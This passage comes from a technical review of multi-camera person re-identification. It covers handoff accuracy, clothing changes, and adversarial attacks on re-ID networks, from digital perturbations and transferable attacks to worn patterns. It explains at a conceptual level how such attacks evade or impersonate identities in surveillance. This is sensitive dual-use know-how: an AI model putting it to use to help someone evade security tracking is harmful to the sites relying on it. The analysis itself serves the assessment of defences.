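The formula assumes that handoffs are independent, which is a simplification. Some people are easier to follow than others, which makes complete successes more common than the formula predicts. Suppose that half the people have a success rate of 0.95 at every handoff and the other half 0.722. The average is still 0.836, but 62% of people are tracked through all three handoffs. Errors can also cause further errors, which has the opposite effect.

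Wu and colleagues report a much better result of their own, in which ReWorld-Track kept the right identity through three handoffs for 95.79% of targets. This strict measure includes only targets with three handoffs that can be scored, and it counts a target as lost for good at its first error.

The 95.79% retention figure differs from the 58% estimate because they come from different data. Retention after a single handoff was already 98.73%, whereas handoff accuracy in the main pedestrian test was 83.56%, so these two figures can't describe the same set of handoffs. Wu and colleagues discuss the retention results under vehicle tracking and mention a separate population of 500 chains, so the 95.79% probably applies to vehicles, and to an easier selection of them than the main vehicle test, where handoff accuracy was 84.67%. It should not replace the 58% estimate for pedestrians.

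Errors compound in these results too. Three independent handoffs at 98.73% would give 96.2%, slightly above the 95.79% observed. The more useful comparison is with a version of the tracker that discarded its uncertainty and started each forecast afresh from the last accepted match:

| Handoff | ReWorld-Track, of targets still correct | Restarted version, of targets still correct |
|---|---|---|
| First | 98.7% | 95.8% |
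| Second | 98.7% | 93.5% |
| Third | 98.3% | 91.8% |

The restarted version got worse with each handoff, even among targets it had followed correctly so far, while ReWorld-Track stayed almost level. Carrying the alternatives forward seems to stop one doubtful match from spoiling the next, but it can't make up for a low success rate at each step.

### Handoffs between overlapping views

Results are much better where camera views overlap. In *Decentralized Multi-View, Multi-Zone Tracking for Scalable Camera Networks*, Voihanski, Sinai and Bobrovsky (2026) divided shops into zones, each with its own group of cameras and its own computer. The computers compare tracks by position and appearance where zones overlap, and merge those that belong to the same person.

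In a supermarket with 11 cameras and two zones, 28 people crossed the boundary between them 137 times. There were two identity switches at the boundary and two inside the zones. In a general store with eight cameras, there were 59 crossings, with no switches at the boundary but 26 inside the zones. HOTA was 89.7 for the supermarket and 80.9 for the general store. These scores are about twice ReWorld-Track's on MTMMC, but the footage is too different for a direct comparison.

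These results also depend on the system delaying its output for a few seconds so it can correct recent mistakes. With no delay, identity switches rose from 4 to 13 in the supermarket and from 26 to 43 in the store. A three-second delay was enough to get the full benefit.

The test conditions were narrow. The two recordings are private and last less than three minutes each, with 62 and 45 people. Voihanski and colleagues also ran a 40-camera test, but it used generated data and measured only speed. They say the method can't connect areas with a gap between them unless designers add a separate re-identification system. The test therefore leaves out the kind of handoff that Wu and colleagues measured.

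In *A Topology-Aware Spatiotemporal Handover Framework for Continuous Multi-UAV Tracking*, Ye, Kyrkou and Kolios (2026) tracked road vehicles between drones with overlapping views. Using the overlap to match vehicles by lane and order of arrival succeeded in 99.8% of handovers in continuous traffic, compared with 74.1% for matching by appearance. Pedestrians don't keep to lanes, so the 99.8% is unlikely to carry over to them, but the 74.1% is not far from the 66.42% for appearance alone on MTMMC.

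### From a benchmark to a guarded site

Woo and colleagues found that association became harder as the number of people in view rose. A guarded site at night may have only a handful of people outdoors, so tracking should be easier there because there are fewer wrong matches to choose from.

In the invented example from the first section, person A looked unlike their stored images, and bystander B led with a weight of 0.42. If B is absent, B's prior of 0.2 goes to waiting, raising it to 0.5. A's weight is then 0.25/(0.25 + 0.5), or 0.33, so the system still doesn't accept A. On an empty site, the system waits where it might otherwise make a false match, but A is no easier to recognize.

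The few people present may also be the hardest for a tracker to tell apart. Staff in the same uniform look alike, and ReWorld-Track's accuracy fell to 74.1% when people looked alike. After an alarm, the people most likely to walk into view are guards on their way to the intruder.

Large sites with few cameras outdoors also leave longer gaps. On MTMMC, accuracy had already fallen to 72.9% for gaps of more than eight seconds. Long absences also add risk because each half-second check is another chance of a false match.

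Low traffic makes the forecast harder to learn, because ReWorld-Track takes its travel times from recorded movements and a quiet perimeter supplies far fewer of them than a crowded benchmark. The movements recorded at the perimeter also come from staff doing their normal work, and an intruder may move differently.

MTMMC was filmed from day to evening, with 21 of its 25 scenarios in sunny weather and four in cloudy weather, so it can't show how a tracker performs on a dark or rainy night. Thermal cameras might help. Woo and colleagues recorded thermal video alongside the normal video, and adding it raised one model's Rank-1 accuracy from 78.8% to 80.7%. They did not test it in full darkness, where it should help most.

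The scores probably leave out some of the hardest sightings. Annotators gave a placeholder identity to people they couldn't identify reliably, whether because the person was too small, badly lit or partly out of the picture. Nobody can score a handoff without knowing who the person was. The actors also changed clothes only between scenarios, so the test doesn't cover someone who changes during one. Re-identification scores fall sharply in that case.

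A site could measure its own rate with staged walks, but a small trial gives only a rough estimate. If 25 of 30 test handoffs succeed, the measured accuracy is 83%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 66% to 93%, even assuming the handoffs are independent.

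## What happens when a person changes clothes between cameras?

When a person changes clothes between two cameras, re-identification often fails even without any adversarial technique. On PRCC, a standard benchmark for this problem, the model in *MINER* (October 2026) ranked the right person first in every search when people wore the same clothes in both pictures, but in only 74.5% of searches when they wore different clothes.

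People change clothes for ordinary reasons, as when they take off a coat indoors or put on overalls at the start of a shift. *Two-Stage Prompt Learning* notes that some may also change to avoid tracking, and that whoever searches the footage often doesn't know whether a change has happened.

### Why a new outfit looks like a new person

A network that recognizes people largely by their clothes places images of one person in two outfits far apart in its embedding space, and may place a stranger in similar clothes much closer. In *Learning Instance-Adaptive Low-Rank Orthogonal Subspaces for Clothes-Changing Person Re-Identification*, Kim and Kim (2026) plotted a baseline model's embeddings of images from LTCC, another clothes-changing benchmark. The images grouped mainly by clothing colour, and images of one person in different outfits fell into different groups.

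Models that weren't trained to handle clothing changes can do far worse. CLIP-ReID, a 2023 method that adapts a network originally trained on captioned pictures, had a Rank-1 accuracy of only 17.5% on PRCC and 17.3% on LTCC in the tests for *MINER*. It scored 12.0% on Celeb-reID-light, a set of paparazzi photographs in which nobody wears the same outfit twice.

The low PRCC score seems to come mostly from the training data. *Two-Stage Prompt Learning* ran CLIP-ReID's published code for PRCC and reports a score of 61.5%. PRCC's training pictures show each person in two outfits, so they include the positive pairs that a fixed-clothing dataset lacks. They also come from the same cameras as the test pictures, which helps. In *Beyond Visual Cues* (Li, Wen and Li, 2026), a version of CLIP-ReID trained on a different dataset with outfit changes had an intermediate score of 45.3% on PRCC.

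That other dataset, AT-USTC, covers clothing and lighting changes with one set of cameras. It contains footage of 270 people in 710 outfits from eight visible-light and eight infrared cameras. The table gives Rank-1 for Uni-AT, an earlier model built for this dataset.

| Query and gallery | Short interval | Long interval, with clothing changes |
|---|---|---|
| Both by day | 97.8% | 36.8% |
| Both at night | 81.3% | 39.5% |
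| One by day, one at night | 50.3% | 29.2% |

By day, the longer interval and new clothes together lower the score by 61 points. At night they lower it by 42 points, perhaps because infrared pictures contain no colour and clothing is less useful to begin with.

Li, Wen and Li report a much higher average for their own model, 94.5% over the six conditions, but it probably doesn't reflect what a live system could do. They had a vision-language model describe the build and other lasting traits of all 270 people, including the 135 in the test set, and fed these descriptions to the network. Adding the text alone raised the average from 55.8% to 93.5%. If each test picture came with its own person's description, the network could have used the text to tell which pictures belonged together. A live tracker couldn't do this for a stranger, because it would have no description already linked to that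 person.

### The benchmarks and the best scores

The comparison table in *MINER* covers 17 other methods. The table below gives the highest Rank-1 that *MINER* lists for each of four datasets, with the mAP of the same model.

| Dataset | Size | How it was made | Best Rank-1 | mAP | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRCC | 33,698 images, 221 people | Three cameras, two outfits per person | 74.5% | 70.0% | *MINER* |
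| LTCC | About 17,100 images, 152 people | 12 cameras, up to 14 outfits per person | 60.9% | 33.3% | *MINER* |
| DeepChange | 178,407 images, 1,121 people | A real surveillance system with 17 outdoor cameras | 66.8% | 27.7% | *MINER* |
| LaST | 228,156 images, 10,862 people | Non-surveillance pictures across many scenes, ages and kinds of weather | 84.3% | 53.5% | Kim and Kim |

On LaST, *MINER* itself reached 83.0%.

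The four percentages measure different things. On PRCC, two cameras show a person in one outfit and the third shows the other outfit, so the test can completely separate same-clothes matches from changed-clothes matches. *Two-Stage Prompt Learning* treats DeepChange and LaST as mixed tests, in which some gallery pictures may show the same clothes as the query. A search can then succeed by finding one of these easier matches. The low mAP on DeepChange fits this explanation, since it means many of the other correct pictures rank far down the list.

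The LTCC score of 56.1% may also be a little high. *MINER* builds on the code of DIFFER, a 2025 method. Kim and Kim suspect a difference in implementation, because DIFFER's starting model already scored 54.6% on LTCC, while two other teams reported about 45% with the same settings.

Scores have still improved substantially. CAL, a widely used method from 2022, scored 55.2% on PRCC, 40.1% on LTCC, 54.0% on DeepChange and 73.7% on LaST. The best scores on these datasets are now 11 to 21 points higher.

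*Two-Stage Prompt Learning*, from November 2026, is newer but does not beat them. It reached 68.0% on PRCC, 53.6% on LTCC, 54.5% on DeepChange and 78.1% on LaST. It uses a smaller network, which can lower scores considerably. DIFFER scored 58.2% on LTCC with a large network but 36.5% with the architecture used in *Two-Stage Prompt Learning*. Some of the recent progress therefore comes from larger pretrained networks, and a site that processes many video streams on modest hardware may not get the highest reported scores.

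### Taking clothing out of the embedding

Hiding clothing colour from the network, the obvious remedy, can reduce accuracy. When Pathak and Rawat used greyscale images to vary the training data in *Colors See Colors Ignore*, Rank-1 accuracy on LTCC fell from 44.9% to 38.3%. The network also needs colour for other things, such as telling the body from the background.

Their own method keeps the colours and trains the network to separate them from identity, without needing outfit labels. One output predicts how much of each colour the picture contains. A second output identifies the person, and training pushes it towards a right angle to the first so that the two carry different information. This raised the LTCC score to 47.8%, and the PRCC score from 61.6% to 66.2%.

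Kim and Kim start from written descriptions of the clothes. A language model describes each outfit, and a second network turns the descriptions into embeddings. These provide a first estimate of the directions in the embedding space that represent clothing, which the software then adjusts for each picture. If the columns of a matrix *G* are the clothing directions, at right angles to each other and of length one, the clothing part of a picture's embedding *f* is

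$$f_c = G G^{\top} f$$

Training then penalizes the share of the embedding's squared length that lies in those directions:

$$L_{\text{ortho}} = \left( \frac{f \cdot f_c}{\|f\|\,\|f_c\|} \right)^2 = \frac{\|f_c\|^2}{\|f\|^2}$$

Suppose an embedding has two numbers and the first represents clothing. The embedding (0.6, 0.8) has a loss of 0.36, while (0.1, 0.995) has a loss of about 0.01. Adding this loss to the usual training objective raised Rank-1 accuracy by 3.8 points on PRCC and 3.9 on LTCC.

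*MINER* changes how pictures are grouped into training batches. It picks a person at random for each batch, then favours other people with similar embeddings, so the batch contains many look-alikes. For each person, it selects pictures from two cameras in two outfits, favouring outfits that look very different. The network has to learn similar embeddings for the same person in both outfits while keeping the embeddings of look-alikes apart.

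Separate runs tested each choice alone and both together. On PRCC, random selection gave 67.1%, choosing very different outfits gave only 67.5%, choosing look-alikes gave 72.0%, and doing both gave 73.6%. PRCC has just two outfits per person, which leaves little to choose from. On Celeb-reID-light, where outfits vary much more, choosing different outfits helped more than choosing look-alikes. The method needs outfit labels and at least two outfits per person, which a site's own recordings may not provide.

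*Two-Stage Prompt Learning* found that averaging clothing information over a person's outfits worked better than masking it, scoring 2.1 points higher on PRCC and 4.0 points higher on LTCC.

The same model can also take an instruction that clothes have changed, that they haven't, or that this is unknown. In these tests, wrongly instructing the model that clothes hadn't changed reduced accuracy more than wrongly instructing it that they had. The first error lowered Rank-1 from 52.0% to 48.5% on LTCC and from 67.0% to 61.4% on PRCC. The second lowered it from 88.2% to 86.1% on LTCC and made no difference on PRCC.

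### Gait, body shape and hair

Other methods use traits that stay the same when a person changes clothes. Gait recognition identifies people by how they walk, usually from a sequence of body outlines. The outlines contain no colour or texture, but a long coat or a bag can change their shape.

*An In-depth Exploration of Person Re-identification and Gait Recognition in Cloth-Changing Conditions* (Li, Hou and colleagues, 2023) compared gait with appearance on the same people. The researchers filmed 200 volunteers with ten cameras in and around an idle factory building. Each volunteer walked the route in seven outfits, sometimes changing only a top or trousers and sometimes everything, and carried a bag once. The resulting benchmark, CCPG, contains over 16,000 sequences.

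The volunteers wore their own shoes throughout, and a network could have recognized them by those, so the team made extra versions of the videos with the shoes, the face or both in grey. Gait recognition did better than appearance-based re-identification in some clothing conditions, and about as well when only the top or only the trousers changed. The team concluded that gait was a promising way to recognize people who have changed clothes.

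Gait and body shape look less essential in later results. Pathak and Rawat list scores on two video datasets, CCVID and MEVID. On CCVID with changed clothes, a 2024 method that combined outlines, body shape and pose scored 84.7%. A large pretrained video network with none of these aids scored 89.8%, and adding the colour method raised that to 90.8%. On MEVID, which mixes changed and unchanged clothes, the same three methods scored 59.5%, 76.6% and 79.1%. The newer networks are much larger, so this is not a fair test of gait itself. Li, Hou and colleagues also note that CCVID shows people only from the front. The results still suggest that a better general network can matter more than an added body measurement.

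Body shape is also limited as an identifier because many people have similar builds. *Two-Stage Prompt Learning* shows similar builds and blocked views as the two typical causes of its failures. Depth sensors, which measure distance, record body shape directly. *MINER* reached 97.2% with overhead depth images that showed no faces, but the people in that test did not change clothes.

When a network can't use clothing to identify people, it may rely on hair, which is an unreliable cue. He and Wan (2026) explain in *MSP-REID* that many methods erase the clothes and direct the network to the head. The software that labels body parts for this often treats face and hair as one region, so the network can come to depend on hairstyle. To counter this, they generated versions of the training pictures with short, medium and long hair. Adding these pictures alone to the CAL baseline raised Rank-1 accuracy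 on PRCC from 55.2% to 61.0%, and the complete method reached 65.1%.

The gain on LTCC was only 1.5 points. None of the tests separates people who changed their hair from people who didn't, so the evidence that the method withstands a new hairstyle is indirect.

### Long distances and infrared cameras

At long range, there may be too few pixels for any of these cues. *SAS-VPReID* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the winning entry in a competition on video from drones and ground cameras. The dataset has 509 people, filmed on two days in different clothes. The drones flew up to 120 metres high, and some people appeared less than ten pixels in size.

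Rank-1 was 37.8% for drone queries against a ground gallery, 25.4% for drone queries against a drone gallery, and 69.7% for ground queries against a drone gallery. The last figure is consistent with 62 correct answers to 89 queries, so it is probably a rough estimate. mAP for that test was only 35.4%. A module that estimates each person's body shape added 0.11 points to the average mAP. Cameras on a fence or building look down less steeply than drones, so these scores don't transfer directly to a guarded site, but they show that body shape may help little when the picture is poor.

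*CMCC-ReID* (Xu, Wang and Niu, 2026) tested re-identification of people who changed clothes and also passed between visible-light and infrared cameras. The researchers combined two existing datasets that showed some of the same people, after checking the matches by hand. The combined dataset has 214 people, each in one outfit on infrared and another in visible light.

| Method | Visible query, infrared gallery | Infrared query, visible gallery |
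|---|---|---|
| Best earlier method for infrared matching | 28.3% | 24.7% |
| Best earlier method for changed clothes | 42.9% | 38.2% |
| Xu and colleagues | 57.0% | 50.4% |

Clothing is harder to ignore in infrared images because the whole body looks about equally bright, which blurs the boundary between fabric and skin. Xu and colleagues mapped which parts of the picture influenced CAL most and found that it suppressed clothing in visible light but relied on it in infrared.

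The order of training mattered. A network that learns to match infrared and visible pictures while it still depends on clothing may learn to match the clothes. The team therefore trained it to suppress clothing for 55 rounds before adding the infrared matching. When they trained both together from the start, the visible-to-infrared score was 42.8%, compared with 57.0% for the staged training.

The 57.0% result comes from a dataset with only three cameras, so it may be too high for a larger network. Uni-AT scored 29.2% under much the same combination of changes on AT-USTC, which has 16 cameras, although the models also differed.

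### Two people in one track, one person in two

Clothing can also cause the reverse error, in which the system merges two people who dress alike. Loosening the match threshold enough to link images of one person in two outfits makes the system more likely to merge different people.

Xu and colleagues measured this separation with cosine distance, which is 1 minus cosine similarity. With CAL, the average distance was 0.729 between pictures of the same person and 1.02 between pictures of different people. Their method widened the gap, with averages of 0.551 and 1.102. Individual pairs vary around these averages, so pictures of two strangers can still be closer than pictures of one person in two outfits.

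Both errors can happen at the same handoff. In the invented example from the first section, person A's likelihood ratio dropped to 0.5, but bystander B's ratio was only 2, which left B's weight below the threshold of 0.7. If A's ratio dropped because A took off a jacket, and B is wearing a similar one, B's ratio might be 8 instead. B's weight would then be 0.74, and the system would accept the wrong person.

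A person whose appearance changes back and forth can end up with several tracks. Suppose a worker wears a coat for 30 frames, takes it off for 30, and puts it on again for 30. The system detects the worker in every frame but starts a new track when the coat comes off. If it resumes the first track when the coat goes back on, that track covers 60 of the 90 frames, and IDF1 is 0.67. If it starts a third track instead, IDF1 is 0.33. When the system resumes the first track, the records seem to show two people taking turns, which could mislead an operator more than an obvious gap would.

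Pathak and Rawat point out that clothing can change within a single video, so one outfit label per video may be wrong for part of it. CCPG includes a mild case of people returning to earlier clothes, since the volunteers put their original trousers back on for the sixth walk and their original tops for the seventh. But the walks are separate recordings to be matched, so CCPG doesn't test whether a system can maintain a continuous track through a change of clothes.

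A tracker could store several appearances under one identity number, so that it recognizes the coat when the worker wears it again. This works only if the tracker linked the first two appearances correctly. Otherwise, it stores a colleague's pictures as the worker's.

### What a live tracker can add

In most clothes-changing benchmarks, systems rank images by appearance alone. A live tracker also has the time and place of the person's last sighting, which can make up for a weak visual match.

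Suppose the tracked person is the only candidate in view, but new clothes reduce the likelihood ratio to 0.5. By the formula in the first section, the system still accepts the match at a threshold of 0.7 if the prior is at least 0.82. The prior could easily be that high in a room with one door and nobody else inside. A system built for unchanged clothes might treat the new outfit as strong evidence of a different person and give a ratio of 0.05, in which case the prior would have to be at least 0.98. A model built for clothing changes could therefore help a live tracker even if it can't pick the right person out of a crowd, as long as it treats new clothes as weaker evidence against a match.

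Place and time are less useful in a changing room at the end of a shift. If six people are inside and come out one at a time, the first to appear has a one-in-six chance of being the tracked person. Matching overalls leave that probability almost unchanged. Changing clothes also takes time, usually out of view, and the prediction of when and where the person will reappear becomes less certain as other people come and go.

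A live tracker usually has fewer people to choose from than a benchmark search does. PRCC's test set has 71 people, so each search has up to 70 wrong people to rule out. If each of them had the same independent chance of outranking the right person, a Rank-1 of 74.5% would imply a chance of about 0.4%. At that rate, with three strangers in view, the right person would rank first about 99% of the time.

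That estimate is much too optimistic, because mistakes are not independent and the right person may not be in view. New cameras reduce accuracy further. None of the earlier methods that Li, Wen and Li trained on AT-USTC scored above 45.3% on PRCC or 38.5% on LTCC.

These benchmarks don't report handoff accuracy or false matches after a change of clothes, and the 74.5% figure doesn't measure either. Measuring them would require a continuous recording in which people change clothes partway through and the tracker can use routes and timing.

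## Why can small changes to an image defeat re-identification?

Re-identification can fail even when a person looks the same in both pictures. On Market-1501, CLIP-ReID normally has a Rank-1 accuracy of 95.5%. In *Prompt-driven Transferable Adversarial Attack on Person Re-Identification with Attribute-aware Textual Inversion*, Bian, Liu and colleagues (2025) reduced it to 40.8% by making changes to the query images that people can hardly see. They prepared the changes without access to that copy of the model.

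### How tiny changes add up

An image of 256 by 128 pixels has three colour values per pixel, or 98,304 in all. Suppose, as a simplification, that one number in the embedding is a weighted sum of these values, with weights of equal size, some positive and some negative. If every colour value shifts by the same small amount, up or down at random, most of the effects cancel out. If each shift instead has the same sign as its weight, every shift increases the sum. The total change is then about 314 times the typical change from random shifts, 314 being the square root of 98,304.

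For very small changes to an image, a real network often behaves much like a weighted sum. An attacker who has the network can therefore calculate which way to shift each pixel value so that the effects add up. Ordinary camera noise almost never combines this way, so a system that works well on grainy images may still be easy to attack.

### Attacking a distance instead of a class

A classifier picks one answer from a fixed list, such as "car" or "lorry", and an attack succeeds if it pushes the image over the boundary into another class. A re-identification network in use has no such list, because the people it compares were usually not in its training images. Bian, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Learn Transferable Generative Attack for Person Re-Identification*, call this an open-set task and argue that attacks designed for classifiers don't suit it.

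The attacker can change the distances between embeddings instead. Let *f*(*x*) be the embedding of a picture *x*, and *D* the distance between two embeddings. An evasion attack looks for an altered picture *x′* whose embedding is as far as possible from the original:

$$\max_{x'} \; D\bigl(f(x'), f(x)\bigr) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|x' - x\| \le \epsilon$$

The limit ε keeps the change small. For impersonation, the attacker chooses a picture *t* of another person and tries to get as close to it as possible:

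$$\min_{x'} \; D\bigl(f(x'), f(t)\bigr) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|x' - x\| \le \epsilon$$

An attack doesn't always have to move the embedding far. Suppose a query has a cosine similarity of 0.80 with the right person's gallery picture and 0.70 with the nearest stranger's. If an attack lowers these to 0.60 and 0.65, the stranger ranks first. Without that stranger in the gallery, the right person might still rank first, so whether the same altered picture works can depend on who else is in the gallery. A live tracker also has an acceptance threshold, and 0.60 may fall below it even when nobody else is in view.

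Attacks made for classifiers can still work against re-identification. Sattar, Bukhari and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial AI through Frequency-Domain Imperceptible Attack on Person Re-Identification*, explain that they often fail because crossing a class boundary doesn't always change the ranking. But Peng, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Residual Perturbation Attack*, used one that moves each picture away from the class the network predicted for it. This lowered average Rank-1 on Market-1501 from 90.77% to 26.45% across four models that they had not used to prepare the attack. The attack probably works because many re-identification networks also train with a classification loss, so moving a picture away from its predicted class tends to move its embedding too.

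### From one picture to any picture

*Adversarial Metric Attack and Defense for Person Re-identification* (2019) claims to be the first systematic study of adversarial effects on person re-identification. Its attacks directly targeted the learned distances. *Beyond Universal Person Re-ID Attack* (2019) sought a single pattern that would work when added to any image, so an attacker would not have to calculate a new change each time. The pattern was meant to disrupt the whole ranking, and the method included a term to help it work on models other than the one used to make it.

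*Transferable, Controllable, and Inconspicuous Adversarial Attacks on Person Re-identification With Deep Mis-Ranking* (2020) also attacked the ranking, but trained a network to produce the image changes. This attack was also meant to fool models that the attacker can't inspect. The short history in *AI Evasion and Impersonation Attacks on Facial Re-Identification with Activation Map Explanations* also covers printed patterns, which have to work in front of a real camera.

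Bian and colleagues later retrained these attacks and tested them, along with two newer attacks of their own, against eight models. They prepared the attacks on models trained with DukeMTMC, another re-identification benchmark. The target models were trained on Market-1501 and searched its images, with an average mAP of 76.7% before any attack.

| Attack | What the attacker used | Average mAP after the attack |
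|---|---|---|
| Four attacks designed for classifiers | One model, one dataset | 51.6% to 59.9% |
| Mis-ranking (2020) | One model, one dataset | 43.1% |
| Universal pattern (2019) | One model, one dataset | 39.8% |
| MTGA (2024) | Three models, three datasets | 23.3% |
| Prompt-driven attack (2025) | One re-identification model, one vision-language model, one dataset | 21.2% |

MTGA, short for Meta Transferable Generative Attack, is trained to transfer between models and datasets. It learns to fool one model on one dataset, then tests whether the changes also work on a different model and dataset, and adjusts. Part of its advantage comes from training on more models and datasets. When Bian and colleagues trained the two older attacks on the same three models and three datasets, mis-ranking reduced average mAP to 31.4% and the universal pattern reduced it to 29.1%. The extra models and datasets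 therefore account for more than half of MTGA's lead over each attack.

The prompt-driven attack uses a vision-language model to represent five visible features, then tries to change them all: upper clothing, lower clothing, hair, shoes and anything the person is carrying. This suits a network that relies heavily on clothing, but the five features explain only part of the result. Average mAP after the attack was 45.8% without the vision-language model, 27.9% with that model's general image features, and 21.2% with the five features.

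That vision-language model was a copy of CLIP-ReID trained on DukeMTMC, so the attacker already knew the design of the model in the opening example. MTGA, which did not use CLIP-ReID, left that model with a higher Rank-1 of 53.7%. The two attacks had similar effects on PASS, a model trained with a self-supervised method, where Rank-1 fell from 96.3% to 16.4% with MTGA and to 14.3% with the prompt-driven attack.

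MTGA reduced the accuracy of two transformer-based models less than that of LSRO, an older convolutional model. TransReID's mAP fell from 86.6% to 37.9% and PAT's from 78.4% to 40.5%, which are still serious failures, while LSRO's fell from 77.2% to 14.2%. MTGA's training models included a transformer, so a lack of training on that type of network can't fully explain the difference.

### Does keeping the model secret protect it?

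Keeping a model private offers weaker protection when attacks transfer, meaning that image changes prepared on one model also fool another. An attacker can then prepare the changes on a substitute without ever querying the real system, so hiding that system's scores from outsiders doesn't help against this kind of attack.

The MTGA tests suggest which secrets matter most. Here the share lost is the drop in mAP divided by the original mAP.

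| How the target differs from the attacker's models | mAP before | mAP after | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different architecture, same training dataset | 65.0% | 7.7% | 88% |
| Same architecture, different training dataset | 77.6% | 24.9% | 68% |
| Both different | 76.7% | 23.3% | 70% |
| Both different, and the target searches pictures from a dataset it didn't train on | 38.0% | 18.5% | 51% |

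Keeping the architecture secret seems to give very little protection. When the training datasets differed, the attack did about as much damage to unfamiliar architectures as to familiar ones. A different training dataset gave more protection, although the first row also used pictures from a dataset the attacker had trained on, which may have strengthened the attack.

The last row most closely resembles a newly equipped site, where the people and cameras are new to the model. It has the smallest relative loss but a lower final score than the two rows above it. The model already performed poorly before the attack, so it had less accuracy to lose.

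A site that uses a public model trained on a public benchmark is nearer to the first row, because an attacker can obtain the same dataset. Training on the site's own footage should make an attacker's substitute model less accurate. That protection would end if a supplier or employee leaked the site's model, because the attacker would have white-box access until the site replaced it.

White-box attacks, which use the target network's own parameters to calculate the changes, can bring mAP close to zero. Sattar and colleagues reduced a ResNet-50 model's mAP to 3.96% on Market-1501 and a different network's to 2.52% on the WB_WoB-ReID dataset. None of their models had an mAP above 80.72% before the attack. In the transferred attacks above, the average mAP on Market-1501 was still over 20%, and in Peng and colleagues' test it fell from 75.69% to 18.77%.

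The gap of 15 to 20 points is only a rough estimate of how much keeping a model secret helps, because the papers used different models and Peng and colleagues allowed larger pixel changes than Bian and colleagues did. Peng and colleagues made a fairer comparison using ordinary image classifiers, testing the same attack on the model used to prepare it and on others. An attack prepared on ResNet-50 fooled that network every time, DenseNet-121 98.0% of the time and a transformer called Swin 71.3% of the time. When they prepared the attack on Inception-v3 instead, it fooled Swin only 45.8% of the time. A defender can't know which substitute model an attacker will choose, so resisting one transferred attack is weak evidence that a secret model is safe.

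### Infrared pictures and written descriptions

The attacks above used ordinary colour pictures, but many guarded sites need infrared cameras at night. An attack that relies on changing colours has little colour to change in an infrared image. *Cross-Modality Perturbation Synergy Attack for Person Re-identification* (2024) notes that earlier attacks had concentrated on visible-light pictures, and presents an attack on models that match visible-light images with infrared ones.

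In 2025, researchers used a single method to attack re-identification models across different image types. It reduced mAP by an average of 55.9%, 24.4%, 49.0% and 62.7% in four sets of results. The 24.4% result suggests that one method doesn't work equally well on every kind of system, but even a loss of that size would add many errors to those that night-time matching already makes.

Some systems also let an operator search for a person by typing a description, which could be useful when a guard has seen someone but has no picture. Wang, Lu and colleagues, in *R2TUA* (2026), attacked this kind of search by altering the stored pictures, since the query is text. Their evasion attack aims to stop the true description from finding the person, and their impersonation attack aims to make a false description find them.

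They tested both aims on CUHK-PEDES, a dataset of pictures with written descriptions. After the attack, the search model RaSa ranked a correct picture first in only 0.11% of searches using the true description, and ranked an altered picture first in 89.43% of searches using the false description. With APTM, another search model, the share of true-description searches that ranked a correct picture first fell from 75.82% to 21.82%, and the false description succeeded in 24.76% of searches. This version of APTM had trained on pictures with random noise added, which may have made it harder to attack. Both tests appear to be white-box, since the researchers prepared each attack on the same kind of model they tested.

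Wang and colleagues also tried altered pictures on a commercial service from the Chinese company Baidu that lists a person's visible attributes. They had no access to its model. In the example they present, the service described the original picture correctly but misdescribed the person's lower clothing in the altered one. With larger changes, it also got the person's gender wrong. One example can't show how often such errors would happen, and the service describes people without matching them between cameras.

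### What these attacks would need at a real site

All of these attacks are digital, so the attacker would need control of the camera, the network that carries the video, or the computer that stores or processes it. Someone with that control could also interfere with the video in cruder ways that need no knowledge of re-identification, so a site has good reason to protect its video stream whichever tracker it uses.

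Unlike a frozen or missing picture, a faintly altered video still looks normal to an operator. An operator who compares the two views can still see that they show the same person and correct the mistake, but needs time to look and a reason to doubt the software.

The published tests also make the attacker's work easier than it would be in live video. They usually start with a clean crop of one person and feed the altered version directly to the re-identification network. In a live stream, the changes would have to survive earlier steps such as video compression, person detection and resizing of the crop. Bian and colleagues cited privacy and legal concerns for testing the prompt-driven attack in simulated surveillance conditions rather than on a working system.

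Most of the image-search tests alter the query but leave the gallery clean, which creates a mismatch between the two. But a tracker collects its stored pictures from the same cameras that it later searches. If an attacker altered a person's pictures in every view, the old and new embeddings might move in the same direction and still match, or they might scatter and break the track. Measuring rank-1 and mAP with a clean gallery can't show which is more likely.

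These attacks also mostly target a single image, whereas a tracker may have dozens of frames of someone before and after a handoff between cameras. Any unaltered frames can still support the right match. If every frame is altered, averaging their embeddings may not help, because the errors may not cancel out.

Information about time and place can partly offset the attack, as it can with a change of clothes. If the right person is the only candidate and has a prior of 0.9, a system with a threshold of 0.7 would still accept the match after an attack that lowered the likelihood ratio to 0.5. An attack that lowered it to 0.1 would leave the right person with a weight of only 0.47, so the system would keep waiting.

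## Do patterns worn on clothing work in front of real cameras?

People wearing specially designed patterns have defeated re-identification in front of real cameras, but only in very small tests. At least two research teams have made such clothes and photographed people in them, and both measured large drops in accuracy. These two teams tested eight wearers in total, and neither tested a tracker that follows people from one camera's view to another's.

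Unlike the digital attacks in the previous section, a worn pattern requires no access to the video. But the attacker can't tailor it to each picture, so one fixed design has to work for every camera and pose.

### How one shirt can look like two

A pattern meant to hide someone from a person detector only has to lower the detector's confidence in each frame. Evading re-identification is harder because the wearer has the same shirt on in both pictures being compared. Re-identification networks rely heavily on clothing, so a bold print would normally make the pictures easier to match. To succeed, the pattern has to make the network produce very different embeddings for them.

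Each camera records the same shirt differently because angle, lighting and colour vary between cameras. An evasion pattern has to make the network amplify these differences, so that the wearer's pictures from one camera stay close together but move away from those taken by another. An impersonation pattern has to bring the wearer's pictures from every camera close to those of one other person.

Angle and lighting also change within a single camera's view as the person walks through it, so the pattern has to exploit the differences between cameras and still work despite the changes within each view.

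A pattern on clothing loses detail as its wearer gets farther from the camera. Market-1501 pictures are only 128 pixels high and 64 wide, so a chest print a fifth as tall as its wearer covers about 25 rows of pixels. If the wearer turns 60 degrees away from the camera, the print looks half as wide. The printer, the lighting and the camera all shift its colours, and folds in the cloth bend some shapes and hide others.

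Tests against person detectors indicate how much these effects matter. In *Adversarial T-Shirt! Evading Person Detectors in a Physical World*, Xu et al. modelled how cloth deforms as the wearer moves. Their pattern fooled a detector 74% of the time in digital tests and 57% of the time on a real shirt. They report that the best earlier physical method succeeded 18% of the time.

*PapMOT* (2025) describes a printed board that confuses a tracker within a single camera's view. Its three designs worked only at distances between 0.8 and 4.1 metres, and generally only when the board nearly faced the camera. The paper includes filmed attacks on the tracker as examples but does not report a success rate for them.

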